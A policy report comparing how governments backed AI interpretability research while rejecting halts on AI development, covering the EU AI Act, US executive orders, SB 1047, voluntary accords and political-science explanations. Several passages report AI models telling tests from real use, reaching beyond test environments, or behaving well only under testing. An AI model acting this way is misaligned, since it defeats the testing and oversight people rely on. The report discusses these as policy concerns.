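European judges have taken a similarly practical view of the older data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving the customer a complex formula would not count as an explanation, because the customer could not be expected to understand it. It suggested that a company might instead tell customers how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender, for example, could tell an applicant that one fewer missed payment would have been enough. A tool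 like LIME can help to find such an answer without anyone examining the network's internals.

A company will normally meet a duty like this with the cheapest existing method that satisfies the regulator, whereas a grant pays for methods that don't exist yet and may not work or benefit any customer. Supporters of legal duties can reasonably argue that such duties encourage research by creating a market for better explanations. How much they encourage it depends on whether regulators check that an explanation is faithful to what the system did. If regulators check only that customers can understand the explanation, companies have little reason to pay for anything deeper.

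The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter covers the documentation of details such as a model's size, design, training data and energy use. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models and requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks.

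Interpretability has a small part in the code's safety chapter. The experts listed emerging safety measures that companies might use, including methods for making a model's chain of thought transparent. (A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.) A company can choose other measures, so it can follow the code in full without studying its networks' internal workings.

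### Two international documents

Interpretability also appears in documents written jointly by researchers from several countries, such as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers, including staff of the British and Japanese AI institutes, employees of the leading American companies, and researchers from China. The document divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use, with interpretability as one technique among many. The participants argued that rival countries and companies can share some safety research because all of them gain from it, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. The document does not commit any government to spend money.

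The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries nominated its advisory panel. In the January 2025 first edition, the experts wrote that developers still understand little about how their models work, and that methods for explaining them were at an early stage. In the February 2026 second edition, they reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, although the report does not recommend policies.

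### How the three compare

Britain, China and the EU have all named interpretability as a goal and funded research on it. They differ most on instruction, the level of endorsement between naming a goal and funding research.

| Government | Names it as a goal | Instructs someone to act | Pays for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UKRI's aim of leadership in explainable AI by 2031 | UKRI sets its own priorities within government strategy | Up to £10 million from UKRI, and part of the £27 million Alignment Project |
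| China | State Council plan of 2017 and the safety framework | The framework calls for research without assigning it to an agency | 22 to 30 million yuan planned for 2026, mostly for applications |
| European Union | Titles of research calls | The AI Act instructs companies to explain, but not to do research | €15 million call in 2024 |

None of the other governments has issued an instruction as specific as the one the White House gave DARPA. This doesn't seem to have held Britain back. UKRI's call names mechanistic interpretability and sets aside money for explainability alone, whereas AI Forge's interpretability projects share a programme with work on control and robustness.

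Public trust is the most common motive. UKRI and the White House both expect people to use AI more once they understand it better, and EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act partly to promote the adoption of trustworthy AI. Scientific standing matters to both Britain and China, though China's foundation says so more bluntly. Concern about losing control of AI appears in the British and Chinese safety documents and, to some extent, in DARPA's list of research challenges.

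Defence is a much stronger motive in the United States than elsewhere, and most of AI Forge's sponsors are military or intelligence bodies. UKRI's call mentions national security only as one of several fields where AI matters. Only China uses an explainability programme to fund so much applied science. The EU alone holds that a person has a right to an explanation, whether or not it makes AI safer or more widely used.

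The EU has also come closest to requiring explainability before an AI system is released. A company may not sell a high-risk system there unless its users can interpret the output. But the rule covers uses such as lending and hiring, and companies can meet it with today's methods. It would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model that nobody understands.

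## How have proposals to limit AI development fared?

While governments were deciding to back interpretability research, campaigners and legislators were asking them to restrict AI development itself. The measures they proposed or adopted are of four kinds, which would mean different things for a company that wants to build a new model:

- A **halt** forbids the company to train the model.
- A **condition on release** lets the company train the model but not release it until it has met some requirement, such as passing a safety test.
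- A **disclosure duty** lets the company train and release the model when it likes, provided that it gives the government or the public certain information.
- A **voluntary promise** commits the company to something like testing the model or sharing it early, but the company can break the promise without breaking the law.

Halts and conditions on release are development limits. Disclosure duties and voluntary promises are not, although they may make a company more careful.

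### A pause letter, a threshold and a veto

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no government imposed a pause and the leading companies carried on.

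President Biden chose milder measures. In 2023 the White House obtained promises from leading developers to test their models before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed that October, legally required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic (text on GovInfo). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could help someone design a pathogen.

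Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in under two weeks:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum all the time, so training would take longer. Still, the government would have known about every company able to train such a model in a few months, whether or not the company had started training.

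The order required any company over the threshold to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. If testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to report the result and anything it had done to reduce the danger, but it did not have to wait for permission to release the model.

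California's legislature went further in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to meet several conditions before training, including being able to shut a model down completely at short notice, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to test the models for safety before releasing them, The Hill reported.

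Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

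That objection applies more to the bill's threshold than to safety tests. Legislators could have answered it by adding a lower threshold for specialised models, as Biden had done for biology. But Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, and a second threshold would have brought more companies under the law.

### Repeal and new names

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and confirmed this in a letter to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The revocation ended the federal requirement to report on large models, six months before the AI Action Plan recommended removing more rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

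The British and American institutes that test AI models both dropped "safety" from their names in the same year. The British government said its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the American institute became CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Testing continued after the renaming. The American institute had signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under its old name, according to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*. In 2026, under its new name, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the newsletter Superintelligence reported. Neither institute ever had the power to block a release, so the word "safety" in their old names had never meant a limit on development.

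### Calls to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a new statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. (The "super intelligence" that US agencies have had to write since September 2026 means AI of any kind, because the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains.)

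Few people at the leading AI companies signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signatories, none of them in leadership. Across eight companies, the only chief executive it found to have signed was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai.

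The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to enforce a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes that countries move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university computing centres as well as AI companies. Some training would still be allowed, but only if both American and Chinese inspectors approved it, and an international body could pause it at any time.

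No government has adopted a halt. AI company staff have been more willing to sign a statement about the pace of frontier development. A copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People can want a slower pace without wanting a ban, so the number of signatures doesn't show that support for a ban had grown.

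### Thirty days with the government

The Trump administration became more interested in reviewing models in 2026. Anthropic's judgment that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public partly inspired a draft order on AI safety, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

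He signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, twelve days later. The text of the order in the Federal Register describes a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
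3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The classified tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model could be good at helping people make biological weapons and still not qualify. The order also rules out mandatory licences or approval for new models, so the arrangement is a voluntary commitment.

Officials went through the details of the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House on 4 August, but decided not to publish them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models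 that worry Washington most, from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Companies would reportedly also limit their employees' access to a model during the review. This could matter more to a company than the delay to its launch, because engineers often use unreleased models in their work. A voluntary review might therefore slow a company down more than Biden's compulsory reports did.

Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, but Levi and colleagues warned that those companies might find it harder to win government contracts, which would make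 Thierer's description more accurate.

### Disclosure and audits

State legislatures were meanwhile passing binding laws. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another California bill, SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue, so publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

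Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits go beyond disclosure because an outsider checks what the company has reported. But they don't hold up any particular release, so the law is still closer to a disclosure duty than to a condition on release.

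Two months later, six companies voluntarily promised audits. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, a separate internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone.

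The companies also agreed that their models should not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. If a model did so again after the accord, internal controls should detect it. If they failed to, the auditor should find out why, and the board committee should make sure that somebody fixed the problem. The accord would give the government no new power to act if nobody did.

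Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force is to carry out the accord and may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards.

### Burnham's proposal

International agreements had so far imposed few requirements. In February 2026, 86 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). In September, the United States persuaded members of the G20, a group of large economies, to support principles that include weighing the cost of delaying new products, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).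 G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles at a summit in Florida in December.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. In a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, he warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

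Burnham's reason resembles MIRI's, but his remedy is much milder. Three of the four subjects of his compact could fit into the accord the six companies have already signed, and none requires anyone to stop training a model. Human oversight could become a real limit if countries agreed not to train systems that improve themselves, but Burnham has not proposed that. Business Quarter reported in December that he had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

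### What governments accepted

| Measure | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Halt | No government imposed it |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Disclosure duty | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Condition on training and release | Newsom vetoed it |
| Ban on superintelligence (2025) and MIRI's treaty | Halt | No government adopted either |
| California, New York and Illinois laws (2025–2026) | Disclosure duty, with audits in Illinois | All three states enacted them |
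| June 2026 order | Voluntary promise | Companies agreed to the framework in August |
| Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Voluntary promise | Six companies signed |
| Manchester Compact (2026) | Undecided, probably a voluntary promise | Proposed for 2027 |

Governments have rejected every proposed halt in the table, as well as the table's only proposed condition on release. The EU's rule for high-risk uses such as lending is a condition on release, but it doesn't limit how powerful a model can be. Voluntary promises have met the least resistance.

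Disclosure duties have a mixed record, since Trump removed one while states were preparing others. The state laws may not last. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws. Members of both parties have also proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that the public could question such an agency, unlike the national security officials who run the June framework. Depending on what Congress passes, companies could face a national disclosure duty or fewer duties than they have now.

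## Why was interpretability easier to endorse than limits?

The United States, Britain, China and the EU all pay for interpretability research, and none of them has adopted a halt on AI development. At least six things could explain the difference:

- Research costs AI companies nothing.
- It promises wider use of AI, above all in defence.
- Agencies already do this kind of work and need no new law for it.
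- A country can fund research alone, but officials who limit their own companies may fear that rivals won't follow.
- Officials who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to study it.
- The word "interpretability" has stayed out of the party disputes over "safety", "bias" and "misinformation".

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things. Much of the evidence about motives comes from Dean Ball, who wrote most of the AI Action Plan at OSTP and gave long interviews soon after he left. He was describing his own work, so he had reason to make it sound well planned. After those interviews, he joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

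### One research topic among several

The White House endorsed interpretability along with robustness, control, evaluations, new kinds of AI and scientific datasets, and gave no instruction specific to interpretability. Bullock listed the testing of frontier models for security risks before interpretability in his highlights from the plan. So a good explanation has to account for a general preference for research, and one that works only for interpretability is probably wrong.

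The preference for research doesn't extend to subjects the government objects to. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled its contract with the consultancy that ran the national climate assessment, a report that Congress requires. In *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (The Honest Broker, 2025), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described the cancellation and corrected press reports that the whole climate research programme had lost its funding.

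Political scientists have long argued that the type of policy shapes the politics around it. As Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, explains, Theodore Lowi classified policies by how likely the government is to use coercion and how directly it applies to people. James Q. Wilson looked instead at whether a change concentrates or spreads its costs and benefits. Wilson's former student Paul Quirk gives the four resulting categories in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012):

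| | A few people pay | Many people pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people benefit** | Interest-group politics | Clientelist politics |
| **Many people benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics | Majoritarian politics |

Research grants fall under clientelist politics. If AI Forge cost $30 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, each American would pay about nine cents, too little for anyone to organise a campaign against it. But the researchers who benefit have a strong reason to ask for funding. Bau and McGrath did so in *AI Action Plan RFI*, when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan. David Bau leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a startup that develops mechanistic interpretability techniques.

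A development limit is a case of entrepreneurial politics. Its costs fall on a handful of companies that will certainly notice them, while its benefits are spread over the whole public, so somebody has to take up the cause with little prospect of reward. Lowi's approach also implies that a limit is harder to endorse than a research grant, because only the limit coerces companies.

Quirk thinks Wilson's categories leave out whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives, and he argues that nothing matters more in a polarised period. The cancelled climate contract supports his view, since climate research also spreads its costs thinly.

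### The cost to companies

If the cost to AI companies determines which measures governments adopt, governments would adopt less costly measures more readily. The proposals roughly fit this pattern, since no government adopted a halt, while companies readily made voluntary promises.

Climate policy follows a similar order. ScienceBlog's *The Climate Policy Trap* describes subsidies such as solar tax credits as easy to sell, because nobody loses a job immediately and energy bills don't jump. *Institutions, climate change* (2019) finds that proportional voting makes politicians safer at elections, so they are freer to impose short-term costs. Close ties between industry and the state also help, because the government can then compensate the losers. The US has neither proportional voting for Congress nor a scheme to compensate AI companies for a limit, so on this theory a limit should be especially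 hard to pass there. Most EU countries do vote proportionally, and the EU passed the AI Act. This fits the theory, but the EU also has fewer frontier AI companies that would oppose a limit.

Research may even save companies money. DARPA says it wants to "de-risk" its research challenges and create ways for frontier companies to invest in them. In other words, the government pays for the early work, when failure is most likely, and companies can take over what succeeds.

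Still, the three large AI companies whose March submissions appear earlier did not ask for interpretability research. It cost them nothing, which explains why they didn't object to it, but not why anyone in the White House wanted it.

The administration has also accepted costs to American companies when it had a strong enough reason. The plan calls for firmer enforcement of export controls on AI chips, which cost Nvidia sales. Regulation can also help companies. *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, by the economist George Stigler, argues that regulation often serves the industry it regulates, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes. OpenAI and Google nevertheless asked for protection from state laws rather than for rules that small competitors could not afford to follow, which suggests that they expected to lose from regulation.

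*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, one company builds a general-purpose AI system, and another adapts it for a particular use. If the standard is weak and applies only to the company that adapts the system, safety can fall, presumably because the builder leaves the safety work to its customer. If suitable standards apply to both companies, both can be better off than with no regulation. Each can then invest in safety knowing that the other must too.

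In that model, a company that opposes all regulation makes a mistake. But the model covers safety standards, which leave companies free to sell their products. A halt would take away the product, and no commitment from the other company would make up for that.

### Wider use, above all in defence

The White House and DARPA both expect interpretability to help people use AI in high-stakes work. Ball confirmed this motive in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, where he called adoption a theme in every item of the plan. He said that interpretability and control were of "deep importance for the military". For example, when he asked OpenAI's o3 about AI policy, the model had information about his work on the subject at the White House. He wondered whether this changed its answers and thought nobody understood such effects well. A general asking a model about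 an enemy's plans would have the same worry, and Ball expected DARPA to invest significantly in the problem.

The hope of wider AI use also appears in governments that care less about defence. UKRI's £10 million call for explainable AI, for example, is mostly about trust and adoption in fields such as healthcare and finance. This hope therefore explains more than military need, which mainly explains why the American instruction went to DARPA.

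However, governments can also regulate AI to encourage its use, as the EU hoped to do with the AI Act. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* points out that rules can make a fast-changing market more predictable, which encourages long-term investment. A government that wants people to use AI more could therefore pay for research, pass rules, or do both.

Ball saw rules mainly as obstacles. He told The Cognitive Revolution that some laws require a person to survey a construction site, although drones with AI could watch it all the time. This is a fair complaint about rules that assume only people can do a job, but it has little bearing on a rule that new models must pass a safety test, which might make a builder more willing to trust the drone. The goal of wider AI use explains why officials wanted interpretability research, but only an additional belief about regulation explains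 why they didn't also want required safety tests.

### No new law

Ball told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that each of the plan's objectives came with actions that agencies could take "with existing statutory authorities and budget". He had little choice but to work within existing powers and budgets, because OSTP controls no budget and cannot give orders to other agencies. According to Wiblin, Ball also said that he asked AI models to list every legal power the government had on a given issue.

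The government could support interpretability research without a new law. DARPA had already run its Explainable AI (XAI) programme, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had directed agencies to support AI research. A licence for training large models would have needed a new law, which OSTP could not enact by itself.

The plan also depended on agencies' support. In late April, Ball had a draft that he estimated was about 75% similar to the final version, and he spent the next two and a half months persuading agency leaders to back it. It is much easier to persuade an agency to run a research programme in its own field than to start regulating an industry.

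This is good evidence because the person who chose the actions described the rule he used. But the rule explains less than it first seems to. President Biden used existing law in 2023 to make companies report on their largest models, and Trump could have kept that requirement without Congress. In California, the legislature had already passed SB 1047 when Governor Newsom vetoed it. A lack of legal authority can explain why the plan has no licensing system, but not why Trump dropped the reporting requirement or why Newsom vetoed the bill.

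### Fear that rivals won't follow

Trump refused to sign the first draft of his 2026 order on reviewing models because, he said, he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead in AI. The fear of losing that lead also explains why the administration could accept export controls, which cost an American company money but slow China down. Interpretability research doesn't raise this fear, because the US loses nothing if China doesn't study its own models.

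Climate policy has the same problem. *Crowdfunding for Effective Climate Policy* projects that emerging economies will produce 75% of all emissions by 2040, so rich countries cannot solve the problem by cutting only their own. Its comparison of ten policies ranks public clean energy research above even carbon taxes, because cheaper clean technology spreads to every country.

Interpretability research could spread in the same way, and DARPA does want teams to publish their results under an open licence, but companies have less reason to adopt it. A power company in India will buy a solar panel that is cheaper than coal, whatever it thinks about the climate, and cheap panels replace coal plants. A tool that shows why a model lies doesn't replace the model or save an AI company money in this way. The company has to want to know why its model lies, and it may have to delay a release to fix what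 it finds.

If fear of rivals were the main obstacle to limits, a treaty that binds every country should attract more support than a limit in one country. MIRI designed its proposed treaty to address this fear, with inspectors from both the US and China, but no government has adopted it. Officials may doubt that inspectors would catch every violation, but they may also not want the limit. The EU fits the rivalry explanation better, since it has fewer frontier companies to lose and passed the strictest rules. Burnham wants international principles before a British law, which also fits, though he may have other reasons for that order.

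### Agreement between people who disagree

People with opposing goals can support the same research, and American climate policy is a well-known example. In 1989 Senator Al Gore argued for a federal research programme on global change, saying that better research would help build the consensus needed for action. Congress unanimously passed a law creating the programme the next year, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. Pielke, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the law, explained in The Honest Broker that Democrats thought the programme might spur action on climate, while Republicans saw it as a substitute for action. Scientists expected more money, and White House budget officials expected better control of spending that was already growing.

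By 2003 the government had spent more than $20 billion on the programme. Pielke and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz wrote in *Wanted*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that for politicians "research itself served as action". Both sides had expected more research to strengthen their case, and it did. The findings helped people who wanted cuts in emissions, but they also included enough surprises for their opponents to keep arguing. Pielke and Sarewitz argued that the US could have improved its energy policy without waiting for certainty, and that scientists who promised to reduce uncertainty had helped politicians to delay.

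Interpretability has drawn support from a similar mix of people. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes the work as "a crucial step" towards using alignment research in government and the military. Nonnecke, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a bipartisan consensus emerging on much of the plan and expected the parties to fight mainly over funding for states with strict AI laws and over "objective" models. Ball himself put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. He thought an AI system was unlikely to turn against people but still wanted the research.

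He also said he had designed the plan to appeal to opposing groups. He described it to The Cognitive Revolution as "deeply positive sum", meaning everyone could gain, and advised people in government to look for unusual coalitions.

This shows that a broad group could agree on the research. It does not show that officials disagreed about the danger and settled on research as a compromise, and no public account of the drafting describes such a dispute. Most agencies saw only the parts of the plan that concerned them until the very end, so they had little chance to argue about its overall view of risk.

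Ball's case for delay also only partly fits the climate precedent. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that early regulation can lock a country into the wrong rules, and that governments should take "small things now" until they know more about the technology. A rule written today might, for example, damage open models, which he thinks could stop a few companies from gaining too much power. But his examples of what governments need to learn were whether AI companies will become like utilities or like monopolies, and whether future models will keep learning after release. Interpretability research won't settle the first question, and it would answer the second only after somebody has built such a model.

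Ball had opposed SB 1047, but trying OpenAI's o1, which was much better at reasoning than earlier models, convinced him that dangerous abilities might arrive sooner. He later supported SB 53. If politicians respond as he did, a striking new ability may do more to build support for regulation than an interpretability result.

He also gave encryption as an example of when governments should act early. Mathematicians are almost certain that large quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, so the US government has already set standards for new encryption that can resist them. Few people dispute that danger. The contrast with AI suggests that disagreement about AI risk helps keep governments at the research stage, though the encryption standards also cost less than a limit on AI would.

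### Words without a party

The plan recommends more work on interpretability. It also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that words like "misinformation" provoke the American right because many conservatives believe social media companies used fact-checking to suppress their opinions. He agrees with them.

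He also said that a year earlier many people on the right would have dismissed loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff". Then they began to worry about the political values of chatbots. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot is secretly biased soon has to ask how to tell what a model will do, which is also a central question in AI safety. A party dispute therefore led people to interpretability, although the word itself was not part of it.

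Vocabulary probably didn't matter a great deal, since other terms from AI safety remained in use. DARPA's guide for researchers discusses "misalignment", "rogue behavior" by an AI scientist, and goal misgeneralization, in which a skill that worked in training fails in a new situation. The list of unwelcome words seems fairly short.

Wording also doesn't explain why limits failed. Newsom, a Democrat with no objection to the word "safety", vetoed SB 1047. The Trump administration described its model reviews as a matter of national security but still made them voluntary. Wording probably did help interpretability survive the change from Biden to Trump, but that is a smaller effect. The same research might have fared worse in 2025 if it had still been listed under ethics, where Biden's research plan had put most of it.

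### Governments that regulate and pay

Hostility to regulation does not fully explain why governments fund interpretability, since the EU both regulates AI and funds this research. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) observed that the EU was introducing rules on automated decisions while its public bodies and their industry partners committed over €3 billion to AI and robotics research. Only part of that sum could have gone to explaining AI, but the EU has since funded explainability directly and passed the AI Act.

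The Biden administration is a better comparison because it worked with the same Congress, agencies and companies. It required reports on the largest models, while NSF funded its own safety programme and the National Deep Inference Fabric. Trump ended the reporting requirement but kept supporting the research. Hostility to regulation therefore explains why that support came without rules in 2025, but not why the government gave it. Even the governments that regulate most have not imposed a halt, which suggests that something other than ideology makes halts difficult.

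### Were they ever alternatives?

Many people who want limits also want interpretability research, so it may be misleading to describe governments as choosing one over the other. In MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, Americans for Responsible Innovation listed research on interpretability and control among the proposals it had shared with the administration, along with tighter export controls and national security testing of models. Anthropic asked for both public funding for interpretability and more disclosure by developers. Ball complained to 80,000 Hours that people "dichotomise" the subject, as if anyone who doubted current regulatory proposals must think there was nothing to worry about.

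People who want a law that lets companies release only models they have proved safe also have a strong practical reason to want interpretability research. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), by an international group of experts, found that existing methods cannot prove that an AI system is safe. No company could meet the law's condition today, so the law would halt releases. If researchers found reliable ways to check what a model is doing inside, the same law would become an ordinary condition on release, like the crash tests a car has to pass.

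The experts described technical and political measures as "highly intertwined" and wrote that governments need resources and political will to put technical solutions into practice. For instance, a researcher might discover that a model behaves well only during tests, but the discovery will not stop the release unless the company or a regulator acts on it.

Pielke and Sarewitz would reply that policies can be compatible in principle and still compete in practice. A minister who has just announced a research programme can tell worried voters that the government is dealing with the problem. Delay may also make the eventual rules harsher. According to ScienceBlog, researchers at Princeton and the University of California, San Diego, modelled American energy policy up to 2050 and found that governments that start with subsidies need tougher penalties later than those that start with penalties.

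But it is hard to show that research displaced regulation in either case. Pielke and Sarewitz don't demonstrate that Congress would have cut emissions without the climate programme, and it might well have done nothing. For AI, officials gave other reasons for refusing limits. Trump cited the American lead, and Newsom cited a false sense of security and the risk to innovation. Neither gave interpretability research as a reason to wait. The EU and the Biden administration also had research and rules at the same time. On the evidence so far, governments made two fairly separate decisions, and research was the easier one.

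### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the explanations by how well they survive these tests.

| Rank | Explanation | What it explains best | What it can't explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cost to companies | Which kinds of limit failed, under both parties and in several countries | Why officials wanted the research | Mostly inference from what governments accepted |
| 2 | Wider use of AI | Why officials wanted the research | Why they didn't choose rules that also build trust | Stated by the White House, Ball and UKRI |
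| 3 | Fear of rivals | American reluctance to slow its own companies | Why no government adopted a treaty | Stated by Trump; inference for Britain and the EU |
| 4 | No new law needed | The kind of actions in the AI Action Plan | Trump's removal of reporting duties and Newsom's veto | Stated by Ball |
| 5 | Agreement despite different views of the danger | The breadth of support for the research | Whether officials disagreed during the drafting | Ball's stated aim for the plan; otherwise inference, helped by the climate case |
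| 6 | Vocabulary without a party | How the research survived the change of president | Why Democrats also rejected limits | Ball's account of the right; otherwise inference |

Cost is the strongest explanation, although no official gave it as the reason for backing interpretability. It is the only explanation that predicts how readily governments endorsed each measure, from halts to voluntary promises, and it fits both a Democratic governor and a Republican president. The goal of wider AI use has better direct evidence, but governments could pursue it through either research or rules.

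The order of the top two reasons is debatable. The EU imposed real costs on companies that sell high-risk AI systems, partly because it thought people would use AI more if they could trust it. If other governments came to believe this, the hope of wider use would give them a reason to set conditions on release as well as to fund research.

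## Can interpretability deliver what governments expect of it?

The White House and DARPA expect interpretability research to help people explain a model's output, predict how the model will behave, work out why a failure happened, and justify using AI where lives are at stake. But DARPA writes in its guide to AI Forge that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and that many of them find correlations rather than causes.

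### Explaining an output

In May 2026 Anthropic researchers published a tool that tries to describe in English a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of Claude to write the descriptions and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Nobody knows what the activations encode, so the researchers cannot check a description directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that they instead count a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the activations accurately from it.

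score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

The tool scores 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A description can contain false statements even when its score is good. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore trust a theme that recurs across several neighbouring words more than any single detail.

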